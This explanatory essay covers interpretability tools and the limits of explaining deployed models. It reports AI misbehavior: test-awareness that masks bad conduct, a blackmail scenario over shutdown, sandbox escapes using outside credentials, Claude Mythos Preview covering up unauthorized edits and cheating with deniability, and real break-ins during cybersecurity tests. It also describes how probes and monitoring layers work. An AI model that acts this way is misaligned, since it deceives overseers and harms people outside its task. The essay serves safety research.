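Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid the labor of labeling features, but each use takes far more computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the variance explained from 38% to 71%. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision normally used for training, so this stage took no more than about 2 × 10²¹ operations. That is at most three times the estimate for the million-feature Gemma 2 dictionary, but it excludes the initial training on summaries. The team warns that training NLAs for the largest commercial models may be prohibitively expensive.

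The larger problem is that an NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe one activation. Describing one activation for each token of a 10,000-token conversation would take 5 million tokens, and the team considers this impractical for much longer conversations.

The table gives the estimated compute needed to apply each tool to one token at one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Running the model itself takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. A linear probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each entry of the activation.

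| Tool | Operations per token | Compared with running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 7,000 | 0.00004% |
| Dictionary with 16,000 features | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 0.6% |
| Dictionary with 1 million features | 7.5 × 10⁹ | 40% |
| NLA | 9 × 10¹² | 500 times as much |

The dictionary figures count only the encoder, which is enough to see which features are active. A company could run thousands of probes on every conversation at negligible expense, and it could also afford to run a small dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that probes or SAEs might scale to every token of a large training run, while NLAs can't. But each probe needs its own labeled examples, such as the roughly 4,000 training prompts in DeepMind's test on harmful requests.

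## Explaining a particular answer or action of a deployed model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets, and it advises against it. The chatbot will give reasons if asked, but a reliable explanation has to come from its computation, because those reasons may not reflect how it reached the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59, but its attribution graph showed no sign of that.

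### What a full explanation would need

A language model computes each token separately, so an explanation of a 400-token answer has to cover all 400 tokens. An attribution graph for "avoid" shows only why the model chose that word after "It's best to". To learn why the answer opened that way, a researcher needs graphs for those earlier tokens too, and then has to join the graphs.

Through attention, each token can draw on all the earlier ones, which makes 79,800 pairs of tokens within the answer alone. Most of these pairs hardly matter, but an ordinary attribution graph can't show why the others do, because it holds the attention pattern fixed. The method by Kamath and colleagues can show this for one position at a time.

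The chatbot's input also includes much more than the question, such as the company's standing instructions, earlier messages, and perhaps a leaflet that the user uploaded. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that even on short, simple prompts its method captured only a fraction of the total computation. Anthropic expected to need a better method and better ways to interpret the results, perhaps with help from AI, before it could handle the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning.

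The decision often happens in that reasoning. If the model reached "avoid" during its reasoning, a graph for the answer will mostly lead back to the reasoning text, and the researcher has to start the analysis again from there. Users may see only a summary of this text, though the company can read all of it. Some steps are never written out, like the "Texas" step between Dallas and Austin.

Chance also affects the answer, because chatbots usually draw each token at random according to its probability. If "avoid" had a probability of 70% and "ask" had 30%, the model's computation explains those probabilities but not why "avoid" was drawn. Every later token depends on that draw, so a full explanation would have to include the other answers the model could easily have given.

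Finally, the explanation has to correctly predict cases that the researcher didn't use to build it. Suppose the researcher concludes that the model recognized a known interaction between ibuprofen and blood-pressure drugs. The advice should then change if the researcher replaces ibuprofen with a painkiller that has no such interaction, or suppresses the model's features for the interaction, but not if they change the user's name. If these predictions fail, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, even if it fits the original answer well.

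### Rough arithmetic for 400 tokens

At the two hours per graph assumed earlier, 400 graphs take about 800 hours. If the model wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning first, analyzing them adds 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Both figures are rough estimates based on the time people needed for much shorter prompts, and neither includes linking the graphs or testing the result.

An analyst who graphed only the 20 or so tokens at which the model assigned substantial probability to an alternative would need 40 hours. If a quarter of the graphs gave satisfying insight, as in the Haiku study, and successes were independent, an explanation that depended on three particular tokens would have a useful graph for all three in only one case out of 64. The true share is probably higher, because a conversation that is easy to trace at one token is likely to be easy to trace at others.

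Automation reduces the labor of labeling graphs. Patel and colleagues paid five cents per graph to label those of a small Gemma model, and at that price 3,400 graphs would cost $170. Someone would still have to compute the graphs, and labeling them would not recover what is hidden in the error nodes or left out by freezing attention.

### Was the concept active, and did it matter?

To explain a real model's behavior, researchers mostly pick a single concept, check whether it was active when the model acted, and change it to see whether the behavior changes.

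In a hypothetical safety test, a coding agent deletes files without permission in 2 of 100 runs. The researchers think it may be behaving well because it suspects a test. They find a direction in the model's activations that represents this suspicion, suppress it, and run the test another 100 times. The agent deletes files in 12 runs, an increase of 10. As a control, they suppress an unrelated concept by the same amount and get 4 deletions, so about 2 of the 10 extra deletions can be attributed to disturbing the model. Losing the suspicion can account for the other 8 or so.

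This experiment needs one direction instead of millions of features, and a difference between averages is often enough to find it. It leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including everything a dictionary of features would have missed, and attention runs normally. The result is a count of deleted files, so it doesn't depend on how someone interprets a diagram. The experiment takes a few hundred extra runs instead of months of an analyst's time.

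But the count describes a hundred runs rather than the single run in question. About a third of the 12 deletions would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. The experiment also doesn't show where the suspicion came from or what else held the agent back. A negative result is even weaker evidence. If the agent leaves files alone both because it suspects a test and because it has learned not to delete things, and either reason is enough on its own, suppressing one will change nothing.

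### A persona feature in GPT-4o

OpenAI used this approach on a model that misbehaved unexpectedly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in narrow fields such as car maintenance. The model then also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

The team compared the activity of sparse autoencoder features before and after the finetuning, then steered the models with the features whose activity had increased most. The feature with the clearest effect responds to quotes from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and turning it down in the finetuned model made them less common. This suggests that the finetuning strengthened a kind of character GPT-4o had already learned from its training text, which would explain why finetuning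 on bad advice about cars also affected answers on other subjects.

This is good evidence about a tendency, because the intervention worked in both directions, but it doesn't explain any single answer. The researchers also had a great advantage because they knew exactly which training had caused the change. A large increase in one feature is easy to notice when comparing two versions of a model that differ in only one respect. Someone investigating an odd answer from an ordinary product has no such comparison.

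### Whether Claude suspected a test

Anthropic has most often used internal evidence to find out whether its models recognize safety tests. If a model behaves well only because it thinks someone is watching, its test results are a poor predictor of how it will behave with customers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, often wrote that it thought it was being tested. Before the release, Anthropic's researchers steered against the model's internal representation of being in a test. This increased misaligned behavior in some tests, according to the model's system card. The representation therefore seems to partly explain the model's good results in those tests.

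Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used this work as a case study in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He said the more complicated methods had been basically useless, but subtracting the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts had worked.

The experiment is simple and easy to repeat, but a direction taken from one test scenario and one realistic scenario may also capture how artificial or dramatic the text sounds. Suppressing that direction could make the model less alert to anything odd, including signs that an action is wrong. Part of the increase in bad behavior would then come from this reduced alertness. Checking that the steered model still recognizes obvious wrongdoing would help rule this out.

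For later models, Anthropic could look for suspicion that the model never voiced, by using natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to describe the activations in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives these rates:

| Setting | Descriptions showed suspicion of a test |
|---|---|
| A test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding | 16% of the time |
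| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% of problems |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | Less than 1% |

In the destructive-action test, Claude never expressed the suspicion in its text. In a blackmail test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and also learns something compromising about him. In some runs, Claude chose not to blackmail him and said nothing about a test, but the descriptions still included remarks about a constructed scenario.

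Most claude.ai chats look nothing like programming problems, so real coding sessions are a better comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found suspicion in 4% of responses in those sessions, so the excess on SWE-bench Verified is probably closer to 22 percentage points than 26. These rates indicate that the suspicion was present, but not whether Claude would have deleted a file or sent a threat without it.

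The direction of the effect is also hard to guess. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often think about how someone is evaluating them, which the company calls metagaming. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's behavior depends on what it thinks the test is for. For example, a model that takes an obstacle for a puzzle may try to get around it to show that it can. Finding suspicion in the activations is therefore no reason to assume that the test result is too flattering. In the study, models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests had some value for comparing models.

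Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, raises the same problem on a larger scale. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put the model in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of an evaluation more often than those of any other recent Claude model.

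So the improvement could be real, or the new model could be better at recognizing a trap. Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often and still had a rate of only 3.3%, which slightly favors a real improvement. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the suspicion in these scenarios and count the escapes again. Anthropic says the suspicion makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in the real world. It relies on interpretability as one source of evidence alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing.

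### Why an early version of Opus 4.6 answered in Russian

The most complete explanation so far of an odd action concerns a harmless fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activations with an NLA and found descriptions of a user whose first language was "really" Russian. The model seemed to have inferred this from small, misleading cues, and the inference seemed to have persisted.

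The word "vodka" in one of the English prompts does not seem to explain why the model answered in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". In all five conversations they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language well before the model wrote anything in it.

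This gave the team an idea of what to look for in the training data, where they found faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A translated prompt presumably keeps traces of its origin, such as names, places and turns of phrase. A model trained on these pairs would learn to guess the writer's first language from them and answer in it, which is what Opus did.

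The explanation is convincing because its last step doesn't depend on the NLA. Anyone with access to the data can read the faulty examples, whether or not the NLA's descriptions were accurate. The direct test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the habit disappears. The explanation covers the habit and where it came from, but it doesn't show which layers turned the guess about the user into a Russian sentence, or why the habit appeared in these conversations but not in thousands of similar ones.

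Investigators can't count on finding a cause this way, even when one is known to exist. In the auditing benchmark with the deliberately altered Haiku model, agents with an NLA but no access to the model's training data found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

### Cover-ups in Claude Mythos Preview

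It is harder to explain an action when the question is whether the model meant to deceive. Anthropic faced this question in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too dangerous to release publicly. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) describes three episodes:

| What the model did | What the internal tools indicated | A more innocent reading |
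|---|---|---|
| Added code that gave it permission to edit a file, then removed the code and called this tidying up | Features for concealment and strategic manipulation, and a description of a cleanup "to avoid detection" | It removed temporary code, as programmers often do |
| Found the answer to a task in a database it wasn't supposed to read, then reported a plausible range around it | Descriptions of cheating while keeping "plausible deniability" | It was honestly uncertain |
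| Emptied some files because it had no tool for deleting them | A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing | It took the nearest available step to what the user wanted |

A reader of the transcript could see all three actions, and the internal evidence helps in choosing between a suspicious and an innocent explanation for them. In the database case, the description included the thought that giving the exact answer would look suspicious, which fits poorly with honest uncertainty.

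These findings call for caution because the investigators already knew that something had gone wrong, and a dictionary gave them many chances to find a label that fit. Suppose 300 features are active on each token of a 10,000-token episode, for a total of 3 million activations. If one in 100,000 belongs to a feature with a label about hiding things, the investigators will find 30. A useful check is to compare the episode with innocent ones of the same kind. If the concealment features are just as active when a model deletes ordinary temporary files, their activity is not evidence of a cover-up.

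The NLA descriptions have a related weakness, because they can include plausible details that the activation doesn't represent. If an activation represents someone removing traces of an unauthorized change, an NLA might add "to avoid detection" even if the model didn't represent that purpose. Agreement between the features and the descriptions is useful evidence because the two methods fail in different ways, but they aren't fully independent because both use the same activations.

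The guilt feature needs the most careful interpretation. It may be active because the model represents the action as wrong, even though it went ahead with it. That would be important to know, but the activation doesn't show that the model feels guilty or that the feature influenced what it did.

Anthropic said that such cover-ups were extremely rare and seemed confined to earlier versions of the model. The company was fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means and had no separate goal. Ruling out a separate goal needs more evidence than a few readings of single episodes, because a search that finds no hidden goal may have missed one.

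### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In 2026, some of these questions became urgent outside the laboratory. Anadolu Agency reported in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026) that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into real organizations because the tests were set up wrongly. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an assessment of the cybersecurity incidents and an October 9 report on other unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. The company also published an assessment of a cyber testing incident involving the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.

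Anthropic's interpretability team put considerable work into these investigations, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He writes that understanding such cases often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its context drove the decision.

For a break-in, the logs show which commands the model ran and which systems it reached, but not whether it mistook a real company's server for part of the exercise. In a cybersecurity test, the model is normally instructed to attack something, so a model that believes the whole environment is simulated may be following its instructions. A model that represents the target as a real company and continues anyway has a much more serious fault. Clearer boundaries around the test would help in the first case, while the second would call for changes in training.

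Internal evidence can only partly distinguish these cases. If the activations represent a real company, the model may have considered that possibility and dismissed it, and if they represent a simulation, that idea may have influenced the model less than the instruction to attack. The best test would be to replay the episode from just before the decisive command, suppress one belief or strengthen the other, and count how often the model stops. This would give only a probability for the original run, and it requires an exact copy of the context, which may no longer exist after a long episode with many outside systems.

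### Probes as a first alarm at OpenAI

OpenAI uses evidence from a model's internals earlier in the process, to notice misbehavior while it can still be stopped. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its own internal use of its models. Activation probes form the lowest layer, followed by a model that reviews the behavior, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally people who respond.

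Running probes first makes sense because they take much less compute than investigating agents. The later layers are necessary because even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when misbehavior is rare. Suppose 10 out of a million sessions involve real misbehavior, and a probe catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 sessions. Only about one in 1,100 alarms is then real, although the probe classifies 99% of sessions correctly.

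A probe's alarm also explains very little, because it means only that an activation resembles those from earlier examples of misbehavior. Any explanation of why the model acted as it did has to come from the layers above, which work largely by examining what the model wrote and did. OpenAI's work on measuring alignment also relies on behavior. Its post on the subject describes three approaches: fixed sets of test tasks, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behavior.

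### Why two large teams moved away from full explanations

Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders in March 2025. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) announced a wider change, from ambitious reverse-engineering to what the team calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks problems that matter directly for the safety of very capable AI and measures its progress on test tasks that stand in for those problems. It urges other researchers who share its goals to do the same. Its leading example is the steering of Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic used to answer a question it had to resolve before a release, without decomposing the model.

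Anthropic's team followed a year later. In the update of December 3, 2026, Lindsey writes that the team had historically aimed mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially toward work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behavior. It still does basic research on how models think and generalize from their training.

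One of his reasons is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic also found stronger covert capabilities in Mythos 5.2, though not strong enough to change its judgment that the risk from misalignment is low.

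Lindsey's other reasons are practical. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, so someone has to find the cause and explain it to the public. Developers also need to anticipate how training will affect the next model's behavior.

These arguments are about urgency and don't show that a full explanation is impossible. The growth of unspoken reasoning supports both sides, because steps that a person could once read in the transcript now have to be recovered from the activations. That makes tools that read activations more necessary and a full explanation of any one answer harder.

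### The case for continuing

The main argument for full decomposition, as for keeping dictionaries, is that targeted methods only find what developers think to look for. Anthropic looked for suspicion of tests in Sonnet 4.5 because the model had mentioned it in its outputs. A model with an unfamiliar fault that didn't show up in what it wrote might pass every probe its developers had thought to train. With a complete description of the model's parts, they could look for anything that shouldn't be there.

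*The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on the blog Hyperdimensional, describes what else this would make possible. Developers could switch off the parts of a model that produce cheating or deception, find out precisely why it did something strange, and supervise it in real time with something close to a perfect brain scan. According to the essay, the field is very far from this. It also quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic as saying that a large part of what neural networks contain may be unobservable "dark matter".

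The recent optimism comes mostly from Cammarata's claim that single neurons are already readable. If he is right, researchers could label a model's neurons once, without training a dictionary, and use the labels for every answer. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz collects reactions to the claim. Some people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability called it a major moment in scientific history, while researchers who do were much less enthusiastic. Mowshowitz considers it an important update that makes some tasks easier, but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved.

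Even with very good labels, most of the work of explaining the ibuprofen answer would remain. Qwen3-32B, the model in Cammarata's preliminary audit, has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.6 million in total. Over 400 tokens, that makes 655 million neuron activations. If 3% of the neurons remain unexplained, that is about 49,000 at every token. Even for the labeled neurons, researchers would still need graphs to find out which ones affected the word "avoid", how their effects combined, and why attention carried some information forward and not the rest.
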